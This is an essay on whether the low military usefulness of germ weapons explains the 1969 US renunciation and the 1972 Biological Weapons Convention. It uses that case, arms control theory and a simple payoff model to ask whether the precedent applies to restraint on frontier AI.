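# Low Military Usefulness and the Renunciation of Biological Weapons: Does the Precedent Hold for AI?

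## The renunciation of germ weapons and the argument about their usefulness

A biological weapon, or germ weapon, consists of a living microorganism that causes disease in people, animals or crops, and the means of delivering it. Toxins are related weapons: nonliving poisons made by living organisms. The United States began a germ-weapons programme in 1942 that came to include both. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up germ weapons, without waiting for any other state to do the same. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention ("the convention" from here on) was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

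One explanation for this success is that germ weapons had little military use. Planners thought them unreliable, and a country with nuclear arms did not need them, so giving them up was a small sacrifice. If that is right, the episode is poor evidence about whether governments would give up something their armed forces badly want. That is now a practical question for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because the military value of these models is large and growing.

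### What the United States held and what it gave up

In October 1969 a Top Secret summary of Nixon's options, written by National Security Council staff, listed three broad types of germ weapon held by the United States: lethal agents, incapacitating agents, which make people too ill to fight, and anti-crop agents. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's popular history of the programme, lists two lethal microbes, three incapacitating microbes, one lethal toxin and one incapacitating toxin. Microbes decay in storage, so the military had to replace its stocks every year, but it had stopped doing so during the government's policy review.

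The main dates are these:

- 1925: Governments agree the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war but leaves states free to make and store them. The United States supports its principles, yet the Senate does not approve it.
- 1969: The new Nixon administration spends more than six months reviewing its policy on chemical and biological weapons. In August, while the review is running, Britain presents a draft treaty against biological warfare at a disarmament conference in Geneva. On 25 November Nixon renounces germ weapons and backs the principles of the British draft.
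- 1970: In February the United States extends the renunciation to toxins.
- 1972: The convention opens for signature. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of both germ and toxin weapons and requires states to destroy what they have.
- 1975: The convention enters into force.

*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council's formal order of November 1969, renounced the use of germ weapons and confined American work on them to research for defence, such as immunisation. It also told the Secretary of Defense to recommend what to do with the existing stocks. Scientists could still study the offensive side of germ weapons as far as they needed to in order to know what to defend against. The same order renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept the weapons, both to deter other states from using theirs and to allow the United States to answer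 a chemical attack with the same type of weapon.

Nixon (1969) noted in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that only Canada had backed Britain's draft up to that point.

### Four tests of military usefulness

From here on, "military utility" means what a weapon adds to a state's power beyond what its other weapons provide. An extremely deadly weapon can have very little military utility. In their summary, the National Security Council staff judged germ weapons on four grounds, which can be used to judge any weapon.

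1. Reliability: does the weapon do what its user expects? The staff thought the effects of germ weapons difficult to predict.
2. Control over effects: can the user keep the harm to the intended target? The staff doubted it, even where the target area was large.
3. Speed: does the weapon act soon enough to matter? A country under germ attack would first have to notice, then launch a counterattack, then wait for the enemy population to fall ill.
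4. Redundancy: does another weapon in the arsenal already do the job as well or better? In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons probably would have.

The staff therefore concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They saw only a narrow role for incapacitating ones, in a first strike against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

Unlike reliability, control and speed, which depend mostly on the weapon, redundancy depends on what other weapons a state has. Germ weapons were redundant for a nuclear superpower but might not be for a poor state without nuclear arms. The staff summary described the agents as relatively inexpensive and within reach of virtually any industrial nation. This is the reasoning behind the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" and the idea of an equaliser, a cheap weapon that lets a weak state threaten a strong one.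 A weapon can therefore be of little use to the state that renounces it but valuable to the states it hopes will follow.

The speed test helps to explain why the United States could act alone. Most arms restraint is hard because disarming alone leaves a state exposed to its rivals. But the staff believed that retaliation in kind for a germ attack would come too late to achieve anything. If so, keeping a matching arsenal gives no protection against a rival's. Nixon's written statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), assured Americans that the decision would not leave them vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints".

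Nixon's public case against germ weapons was narrower than the private one. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which covers reliability and control, but he did not mention that they were slow to take effect or that nuclear weapons made them superfluous.

### The argument in five premises

The usefulness explanation, carried over to AI, can be set out in numbered premises, the fifth being the conclusion.

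1. Planners judged germ weapons poor on the four tests.
2. Renouncing them was therefore cheap.
3. The low cost is a main reason the renunciation succeeded.
4. Frontier AI scores high on the same tests.
5. So the germ-weapons precedent gives little reason to expect similar restraint on AI.

The clearest recent statement of the historical argument is *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) by Cross and Carus, who have long studied germ-weapons programmes. They argue, chiefly from the record of past programmes, that few states have built or used germ weapons because the weapons offered little military benefit. They also observe that governments readily sign away weapons that seem useless, especially when signing earns them diplomatic credit. They do not extend the argument to AI, which they discuss only as a possible aid to making germ weapons, an effect they consider unproven.

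The AI half of the argument has a less established defender, Ali Dasdan, a consultant in California. At the end of 2025 he published a working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, invited experts to criticise it, and disclosed that he had written it with the help of AI tools. Dasdan (2025) also accepts the historical premises, holding that the limited value of chemical and biological weapons made restraint easier, and contrasts this with what he calls the "extreme" value of AI to both armies and economies. He argues that a country that presses ahead on AI takes the lead if its competitors hold back and avoids falling behind if they don't, so every country presses ahead, even if all would be safer going slowly. If the staff of 1969 were right, neither incentive applied to germ weapons, since a germ arsenal gave no lead worth having and its absence left no gap that mattered.

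### Which premises are in dispute

All of them, to some degree, though the objections differ in kind.

Tucker disputes premise 1, calling Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". He wrote that extensive field trials had shown the agents to behave fairly predictably, and that none of the agents in the American stockpile passed from person to person, so they could not have started the global epidemics Nixon warned of. Tucker found it plausible that American planners feared the spread of a cheap equaliser, and that Nixon was trying to persuade other countries that germ weapons were not worth the effort, although the secret trials suggested otherwise. This is a conjecture about motive, made in a book review, and the staff summary counts against it. The summary contains the same doubts about reliability and control, yet officials wrote it for one another and classified it Top Secret, so it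 was probably not a bluff, though it may have been mistaken. Tucker's objection also leaves part of premise 1 intact, because weapons that work as designed may still be too slow or add nothing to a nuclear arsenal. Premise 2 could survive even if he is right, because a nuclear power that feared equalisers would have had more reason to want germ weapons gone everywhere.

Premise 2 has a different weakness. Renunciation may well have required little sacrifice, but the weapons' low usefulness was not the only reason. The National Security Council staff called the political consequences of keeping a full germ arsenal unacceptable. Tucker adds that Nixon, under heavy criticism for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, may have welcomed a gesture that deflected some of it. Renunciation also looked partly reversible when officials were weighing it. *Talking Points Prepared for the President's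 Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, published by the Office of the Historian, noted that with a research base and the existing production plant in readiness, the country "could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use". The same notes warned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might want to keep an offensive capability, so not everyone necessarily agreed that the weapons were dispensable.

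The longest-running dispute is over premise 3 and concerns the taboo, a shared belief that a weapon is wrong to use or own, however useful it is. Tucker thinks that moral revulsion, rooted in an old human aversion to poison and disease, has played a key role in keeping states from using germ weapons. Cross and Carus disagree, and name a 2024 work by Bentley as the best statement of the view they reject. They list the unusual stigma attached to germ weapons as one of two main reasons for restraint, but they rank it below low usefulness and argue that states are willing to accept the norm because the weapons are useless. If they are right, a taboo would do little to keep armies from a weapon they wanted.

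The 1969 decision gives some support to their ranking. The Geneva Protocol had condemned gas and germ weapons together, and Nixon, announcing his policy on chemical weapons, spoke of "weapons whose use has been repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Yet he kept the chemical weapons for deterrence. Repugnance was evidently not enough to make the United States give up a weapon it still considered useful. But one government's choice in one year cannot show why dozens of others later stayed away from germ weapons. Tucker's explanation is that the American renunciation itself discredited the weapons.

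The Soviet Union signed the convention but went on making germ weapons in secret. Regis, in the book that Tucker was reviewing, called Nixon's decision naive and one of the great failures of recent political history. Tucker thought this too harsh, arguing that many more states would probably have taken up germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. The renunciation looks successful if judged by how many states have programmes, but much less so if judged by the most dangerous rival's compliance.

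Premise 4 is the least tested. Dasdan asserts the great value of AI more than he demonstrates it, and he touches on the four tests in passing without applying them systematically. He argues that AI has no substitute, so it would not be redundant. He says autonomous drones respond faster than piloted ones but are more prone to error without human oversight, which counts against their reliability. His position is weakest on control over effects. He argues that a race harms everyone, including the winner, because developers may lose control of very advanced systems. A technology its owner may not be able to control fails the second test, and Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because they failed it. Dasdan partly concedes the point when he admits that governments and companies may not take such risks into account. If they do not, AI will look useful to them whatever its real dangers, and premise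 4 depends on perceived usefulness.

His subject also differs somewhat from the premise's. He writes about future systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, while frontier AI means the most capable current models, so claims about one may not apply to the other.

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion follows only in its modest form. If germ weapons were easy to give up because they were useless, their renunciation does not show whether states can give up something useful. Low usefulness may be one of several reasons for restraint, and the nuclear powers have accepted limits on weapons that they value highly. Dasdan goes well beyond the modest form and predicts that voluntary pauses in AI development will fail or quickly collapse. He compares AI with earlier weapons in eight respects, and his prediction relies on more than usefulness. Another of the eight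 is the difficulty of verifying that parties to an agreement comply. A reader could therefore reject premise 4 and still share his pessimism. Dasdan says that certain developments would prove him wrong, such as a verifiable voluntary pause of at least twelve months in which the major developers take part, or a worldwide cap on computing power or capabilities that nobody breaks.

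## How a weapon's military usefulness affects arms control

Dasdan expects restraint on AI to fail partly because the technology is so valuable and partly because states could not check that others were complying. These reasons are connected because the more a weapon is worth to states, the more each would gain by cheating, and the more closely they must watch one another.

### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

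In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that limits on weapons tend to succeed most when they are both highly desirable, meaning that states want them, and highly feasible, meaning that states could make them work. They count a limit as a success only if it changes what states build, deploy or use, and they treat success as a matter of degree because even the best-kept bans have violators.

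The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, the danger of provoking a war or an arms race, and threats to the social order. On this view, military value matters most because states want security above all. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments that gave up chemical weapons have kept their nuclear ones.

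A weapon's value depends on what else can do its job. American officials applied this redundancy test to germ weapons in 1969. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. They lost little military capability, because they could still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have much the same effect in battle.

Feasibility has four components:

- Clarity: states need a line that all of them recognise. "No gas" is such a line, and "some gas" is not.
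- Capacity to comply: armed forces must be able to obey the rule and still fight.
- Verification: each state needs some means of seeing whether others comply, though this can be its own intelligence service and need not involve inspectors.
- Numbers: the fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances.

The feasibility of arms control can depend on how useful the restricted weapon is. Rules on submarine warfare were hard to obey because they took away the submarine's military advantage. Under the maritime law of the early twentieth century, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up the stealth that protected it, and it had no room for survivors. German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War and then abandoned them.

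Scharre and Lamberth built on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) proposed six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, weapons resist regulation if they are effective, if armed forces already use them widely, or if they cause wounds that military hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety, which comes from public campaigns or disgust, makes regulation easier. The effect of novelty has been mixed. Powerful states often try to restrain weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but Watts argues that they rarely succeed.

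Crootof considers only bans and names eight factors. Two concern harm, with a ban more likely if a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. Two others concern usefulness, since states resist banning a weapon that has proved useful or is the only means to some end. The remaining four are how clear and narrow the ban is, whether there are earlier rules on the weapon, how much pressure comes from advocacy groups and public opinion, and how many and which states join.

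Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof both consider effectiveness arguably the most important factor in arms control. Scharre and Lamberth accept this but warn that it is not a fixed rule. They write that most successful bans cover weapons of little use, but states have sometimes given up weapons of real value. Uncertainty about a weapon's value can also hinder arms control. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) thought states were unlikely to accept specific rules on such weapons soon, chiefly because nobody knew how effective they would be.

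### Why inspection can itself be a threat

Even a very useful weapon might be open to control if states could always watch each other closely enough. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why they often cannot. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, they note, though rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why rivals don't agree is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. The difficulty, they argue, is that an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

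Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. Without inspectors, a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ is the weight states give to the next period, and S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is what the cheater can expect to lose. A more decisive weapon raises W and so requires better monitoring.

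Inspections make the inspected state more open, but they may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Past a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is impossible when one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the model, then, a weapon's usefulness does not rule out arms control, but it raises the amount of inspection required, possibly to a level that the inspected state considers dangerous.

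Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, even though these were among their most valuable weapons. Such ships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. The same governments failed to limit air and land forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers and conscripts could quickly become an army. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because it feared inspectors would see how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

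Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the United States in its efforts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could learn about other weapons. American negotiators had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that they could not accept them on their own soil. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one missile plant, for example, a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

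The theory's proponents chose these cases, and a theory about perceived risks is easy to fit to events after the fact. But the cases differ widely in period and type of weapon, and military usefulness alone doesn't easily explain the warship case.

### How much detection a deal needs

This example shows how a weapon's usefulness determines how much detection is required. The payoffs were invented for the example.

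Two states agree not to build a weapon. Each gets R = 3 if both hold back and P = 1 if both arm. A state that cheats alone gets T, which is larger the more useful the weapon is. If the other state catches the cheating, which happens with probability q, it arms too and the cheater ends up with P. A cheater can therefore expect (1 − q)T + qP. Restraint holds as long as this is no more than R, which requires

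q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

| Weapon | T | Detection needed (q) | Temptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly useless | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Useful | 7 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Decisive | 21 | 0.90 | 9 |

The last column gives Dasdan's measure of how hard cooperation is, the ratio (T − R)/(R − P). It compares what a state gains by cheating with what it gains from mutual restraint. He treats a ratio below 1 as manageable and a ratio between about 1 and 5 as a sign of substantial difficulty. A ratio of r requires catching a share r/(1 + r) of all cheating, so his threshold of 1 corresponds to catching half and a ratio of 5 to catching five-sixths. Dasdan gives no ratio for AI, because working out the payoffs would mean putting values on uncertain catastrophes and the distant future.

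If a weapon were nearly useless, a state would still be better off complying even if the other side missed nine violations in ten. If T, the payoff from cheating, fell to 3 or less, the state would comply even without monitoring.

When a weapon has little military use, states have much less need for reciprocity or inspection. In most arms agreements, a state stops complying if its rival cheats, because it needs the weapon to match the rival's. If a matching weapon would achieve nothing, as American officials believed of germ weapons in 1969, the state has no reason to build one. This would explain why governments accepted the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and left a state that suspected cheating to turn to the UN Security Council.

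Low military usefulness does not remove all need for verification. The temptation to cheat differs between states, and detection has to be good enough to deter the most tempted one, such as a poor state that wants to offset its rivals' military strength. A government with no use for a weapon may also want inspections to protect its people from others who might use it.

The example is simpler than any real agreement because it assumes immediate detection, no gain for a cheater who is caught, and no false alarms. Slow detection would raise the required figures.

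### The crossbow and the gun

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the medieval papal ban on the crossbow failed because the weapon was effective. Pope Urban II banned its use against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139. By the end of the century the crossbow was in widespread use, and it remained the standard archery weapon in France until firearms gradually replaced it. They suspect that the popes' objection was political, because a commoner with little training could kill an armoured knight with a crossbow, which made it an equaliser within Christian society.

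That is plausible, but the ban would have been hard to keep in any case. Dozens of rulers would have had to comply, with no one to check on them. The ban also let them use crossbows against non-Christians, so they had a reason to keep the weapons and the men who could shoot them. The case fits the rule that usefulness defeats restraint, but it does not show how much of the failure usefulness explains.

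Japan seems at first to contradict the rule. Guns arrived there in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603, ending a long period of civil war. In 1607 his government ordered all gunsmiths to move to a single city, and it approved almost no orders but its own. From 1609 it paid them a salary whether they made guns or not. Eventually they made only a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years, in a country with half a million samurai. When an American naval squadron entered Tokyo Bay in 1853, the cannons defending the coast were more than 200 years old.

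Scharre and Lamberth, who draw on Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*, accept that samurai culture and its reverence for the sword played a part in Japan's move away from guns, but they give more weight to the country's situation. Its neighbours were weak, the sea protected it, and apart from one brief rebellion the new government faced no serious internal enemy, so there were no battles in which guns would have been useful. In England, by contrast, Henry VIII limited gun ownership to the rich in 1523 but opened it to every male aged 16 or over when he went to war with France twenty years later.

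A weapon's military usefulness therefore depends on the situation. Guns were as deadly in peaceful Japan as in wartime England, but they added little to the power of a government with nobody to fight. Japan is also a poor model for an agreement between rivals. Its government never outlawed guns or stopped making them. It took control of the supply within its own borders, which required no other state's consent, and the policy ended after a stronger foreign power arrived.

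### What 44 attempts show

Scharre and Lamberth's appendix tables list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Going by their descriptions, 24 succeeded, some with exceptions. Six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed as the Cold War's two-power order ended, and five had partial or mixed results. The outcome of the three oldest is unknown.

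Bans on weapons that cause especially cruel wounds mostly held, including those on poisoned bullets, expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Armies had other ways of disabling soldiers, so they lost little by complying. Four of the six failures were attempts to protect civilians, one from bombing, one from landmines and two from submarines. In three of those four, states kept the weapon and promised to restrict how they used it, then broke those promises in wartime. Some successes did involve very useful weapons, above all nuclear weapons, but almost always because states agreed to cap their numbers, keep them out of certain places or stop them from spreading, and few of these agreements abolished any weapons.

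The pattern supports the idea that usefulness makes restraint harder, but the tables cannot test it because they list each attempt's motive and outcome, not the weapon's military value. They also cover only cases where someone attempted arms control. States probably try more often where they expect to succeed, so the weapons they value most may be missing. This would explain how over half of the attempts could succeed even though the authors say arms control is the exception among states.

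### Is the argument circular?

Because information about military value is missing, the usefulness explanation is open to the serious objection that it is circular. People may call a weapon useless because states gave it up, and then use its uselessness to explain why they gave it up. The same problem arises with the crossbow if the only evidence of its usefulness is that the ban failed.

Renouncing a weapon can also make it useless. Once a state stops paying for tests and training, nobody corrects the weapon's faults, and after a generation few officers remain who know what it could do. Beliefs about a weapon's usefulness can also change together with beliefs about whether using it is decent. Scharre and Lamberth argue that governments refrained from using gas in the Second World War because they had learned how little it achieved, but they also suggest that this restraint hardened opinion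 against gas.

To avoid circular reasoning, a historian needs evidence of a weapon's usefulness that does not depend on whether states gave it up. The best evidence would be the results of trials and combat, and what commanders asked for, planned around or fought to keep before anyone proposed a ban. The behaviour of states outside an agreement is also useful, as is secret cheating by states inside one, since a government that risks building a forbidden weapon presumably thinks it worth having. If this evidence showed that a weapon was very useful, and states nevertheless gave it up completely and permanently, that would count heavily against the view that states give up weapons because they have little military use.

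Coe and Vaynman come close to this standard. They judge the temptation to cheat from what officials wrote at the time. For example, they cite a British assessment from 1921, before the first naval treaty, that the Admiralty would soon hear of any new battleship. But even they rely in part on an Admiralty paper from 1932, when the naval limits had been in force for years.

The secret National Security Council summary of October 1969 meets the same standard fairly well. But officials wrote it to help Nixon choose, during a review that was already considering renunciation, and that choice may have shaped their doubts about germ weapons. Trial results from before the review would be stronger evidence, and Tucker claims that those results count against the officials' doubts.

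## The United States gives up germ weapons, 1969

By 1969 the American germ-weapons programme was 27 years old, and Nixon said in a statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents that no administration had reviewed policy on chemical and biological weapons for over 15 years. Washington had ruled out being the first to use lethal germ weapons but, according to the National Security Council staff, had kept open the option of first use for weapons that made people ill or destroyed crops. There is little reason to think germ weapons had become much less useful since 1959, yet the government had gone on making them, so low usefulness cannot be the whole explanation for the renunciation. A full explanation must also cover what prompted officials to review the policy and why they reached different decisions on germ and chemical weapons.

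### How the review came about

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for the review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, the national policy behind them and the government's "public posture". He wanted the National Security Council to consider the matter immediately. Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared the concern. On 23 May he advised Nixon to order a study, citing the uncertainty of existing policy and growing public attention.

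On 28 May, Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, ordered officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science office to report by 5 September on the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the agents and the circumstances in which the United States might use them. He also asked about costs, legal questions, relations with allies and public affairs, so military usefulness was only one consideration from the start.

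Laird had good reason to worry about the public. In March 1968, an accident after a nerve-gas test killed more than 6,000 sheep near Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah. An army study in May 1969 found hundreds of accidental infections since 1943 at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the headquarters of germ-weapons research. Thousands of scientists had signed a 1967 petition to President Johnson against the use of chemicals in Vietnam. By the summer of 1969, Congress was threatening to cut off money, as Wright (1990) recounts in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove $16 million for research and development on offensive chemical and biological weapons, and in August senators attached conditions to the defence bill that restricted open-air tests and required regular reports on spending.

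The study ran late because the Pentagon was slow to deliver its part, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a body of outside scientists, reported in August and recommended ending the offensive germ programme. Within the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Laird's civilian analysts produced papers with opposite conclusions. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability, while the analysts thought the weapons had little value. By late October the Office of the Secretary of Defense was recommending research for defence only.

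Laird followed the work closely. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an annotated list of the documents in its official history, he told his staff to stop using "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. He objected that it lumped together two separate programmes, one for chemical warfare and one for "biological research", a mild term for a programme that held stocks of lethal agents.

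In the autumn of 1969 the United Nations was debating Soviet and British proposals on these weapons. Charles Yost, the American ambassador there, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty unless Washington settled its position.

On 30 October senior officials met for 90 minutes in the White House Situation Room to review the draft study. Kissinger regrouped its eleven issues into three, which were biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol with the related question of tear gas. The minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) include instructions to explain more clearly how offensive research differed from defensive research and to add a specific question about the British draft treaty. The group's revised 51-page report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, was dated 10 November and went to the members of the National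 Security Council two days later.

### The case against the weapons

The staff of the National Security Council gave Kissinger's group four options on germ weapons. The United States could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating weapons, keep research for both offence and defence, or keep research for defence alone. The staff rated the political damage from every option but the last as high or worse. They then asked whether any military advantage would offset this damage, and based their answer on four weaknesses of the weapons.

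The first was delay. Armies had no ready way to detect germs quickly, so they would usually learn of an attack only when people fell sick, and the staff thought any retaliation in kind would come too late to matter.

Delay matters much less to an attacker, who can choose the moment and prepare in secret, so the staff saw some use for incapacitating weapons in a first strike. But the United States had already renounced the first use of lethal germ weapons, and a weapon that is good only for striking first is of little use to a state that has promised not to. The judgement that lethal germ weapons were not militarily useful therefore depended partly on that earlier promise, as well as on the weapons themselves.

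The second weakness was uncertain control, and the weather could also weaken an attack. The talking points for Kissinger, published by the Office of the Historian, called the effectiveness and controllability of both lethal and incapacitating weapons "admittedly questionable". Tucker disputes this, relying on the field trials. Planners also had very little evidence from the use of germ weapons in war to compare with the trials. The report of 10 November states that no one was known to have used them in modern times, although Japan had in fact done so in China during the Second World War.

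The third weakness was short storage life. Replacing the decayed stock of a single anti-crop agent cost about $800,000 a year. Because replacement was halted during the review, the arsenal would gradually have become useless if Nixon had made no decision. Anyone who wanted to keep it had to persuade a president under public attack to start production again.

The last weakness was that germ weapons would be redundant, though the staff claimed this only for an all-out nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. They considered a Soviet germ attack during or after such an exchange a believable but tenuous threat. For smaller wars, they relied on the other weaknesses.

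A secret attack on the American population worried them more. They thought such an attack could not achieve strategic military aims but might kill a large part of the population, quite possibly without anyone recognising the outbreak as an attack. They could suggest only public health measures and better warning devices as defences. An American germ arsenal would not have helped, because the United States would have had no identifiable attacker to retaliate against.

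Nuclear weapons made germ weapons redundant, but that was not the only reason the United States gave them up. The same officials recorded the argument that nuclear weapons were also enough to deter a chemical attack, yet the government kept its chemical weapons, which acted quickly and would force an attacker to fight in the same masks and suits as the defenders. Germ weapons, by contrast, were doubtful on all four counts.

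### The case for keeping them

The Joint Chiefs were the only body that might have supported any of the first three options. Someone wrote "except JCS" by hand into the staff summary's list of agencies in favour of defensive research. The chiefs thought lethal agents might serve as a deterrent and incapacitating ones would give commanders some flexibility, for instance in attacking the site of an amphibious landing.

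General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the programme because it helped to deter an enemy and cost little, and because the United States could not verify what germ weapons an enemy had. Each argument has some merit.

Deterrence by punishment does not require a quick response. An enemy who expects to suffer terribly in a month may hold back just as he would if he expected to suffer tomorrow, so the staff's point about delay does not refute Wheeler's argument. To answer him, the staff must argue that germ weapons were redundant because nuclear weapons already threatened a worse punishment.

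The argument from cost was weaker than it looked. The staff noted that keeping a full capability would have required expanding the existing programmes, so the cheap arsenal Wheeler was defending could not provide one. The weapons' low cost also made them attractive as equalisers.

The staff agreed that intelligence about other countries' germ weapons was "necessarily very limited", and they knew of no country that considered such weapons important to its security. They concluded that the United States could give up its own despite this uncertainty, because a matching arsenal offered no protection, whatever the size of the Soviet stock.

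Laird acknowledged to reporters in December that he had needed to overcome the chiefs' opposition, which he attributed to their looking at the question "without looking at the political considerations". That suggests they were overruled on political grounds, not persuaded that germ weapons had little military use. But they also lost relatively little, since they kept the chemical arsenal and scientists could go on studying germ agents for defence. No senior officer publicly objected when the decision was announced.

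Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger well, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the chiefs resisted because they disliked setting a precedent of giving up anything, and that they would have objected to a ban on fly swatters. If he is right, their opposition is poor evidence that they valued germ weapons. Meselson had lobbied against the programme, was 94 at the time of the interview, and made mistakes in it, such as crediting Reagan with a missile treaty of Nixon's time. But his explanation fits how quickly the opposition disappeared.

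### The decision

Kissinger sent Nixon his recommendations on 17 November, the day before the National Security Council met. A draft of the presidential order, *National Security Decision Memo*, apparently also dates from 17 November. It opens by stating that the president has considered the study and made his decisions, and it limits the germ programme to defensive research. The draft suggests that Nixon's advisers expected little trouble, but it does not prove that he had made up his mind, since staff often prepare orders in advance.

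The State Department describes the meeting of 18 November as focused on chemical warfare, with some discussion of the Geneva Protocol and how tear gas and herbicides fitted into it. Germ weapons, the only class of weapon the president was about to give up entirely, were apparently not the main subject. Kissinger told a British diplomat about the decision on 24 November, and Nixon announced it the next day.

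The National Security Council's formal order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, began by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare". Officials were to speak instead of "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program", much as Laird had asked in the summer. Critics had been attacking both kinds of weapon under one name. With two names, the government could give up one programme without seeming to concede that it should give up the other.

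Wright points out that the order's permission for defensive research was loose, because it distinguished allowed work from forbidden work by the researchers' purpose, not by what they made. The same experiment could be legitimate in one laboratory and not in another. The United States gave up less as a result, because it kept much of its knowledge about the weapons, but other countries would find it hard to tell from the outside whether the Americans were keeping their word. The staff had seen this problem in October, when they warned that a defensive policy would be credible only if the government also decided what to do with its stocks, how open to make Fort Detrick and what would become of Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where the army produced the agents.

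Most reactions to the announcement were favourable. Thirty-five of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising it, and Western European governments approved. Congressman Richard McCarthy, a leading critic of the programmes, complained only that Nixon should have given up chemical weapons as well. The Soviet Union said he had bowed to public pressure. North Vietnam called the decision a fraud because it left out tear gas and herbicides.

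### Why germ weapons, and why in 1969

Public disgust and alarm largely explain the timing. Laird and Kissinger both mentioned public concern when they proposed the review, and the accidents and the action in Congress explain why they thought it urgent. But disgust does not explain why Nixon chose to give up germ weapons, because most of what had angered people involved chemicals: the dead sheep, the transport and storage of nerve gas, and the spraying of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. If he had been responding only to disgust, he would have given up chemical weapons first.

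The review comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same officials considered both kinds of weapon in the same months, under pressure from the same critics, and reached different decisions. They thought chemical weapons useful for retaliation and germ weapons useless for it. This is the best evidence in the American case for the view that low usefulness made renunciation possible. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the weapons differed in other ways. The British draft treaty covered only germ weapons, so giving those up offered a ready diplomatic benefit. According to Kissinger's talking points, defensive research was the only policy that would leave the United States free to support the draft.

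The earliest detailed study of the motives reached a similar conclusion. Ramsden (1971), in *The Ban on Biological Weapons*, a thesis at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, sorted them into outside pressure, arms control aims and problems in using the weapons. He judged the last to be "the final overriding factor" in the minds of Nixon and a senior official of the National Security Council. Ramsden, an army major, worked only from unclassified material and got little help from the Council or the Pentagon, so he relied heavily on officials' public statements, and officials like to present a political concession as a sound military judgement. The secret papers have since partly confirmed his conclusion. They contain the same doubts about the weapons, but they do not show that those doubts outweighed everything else.

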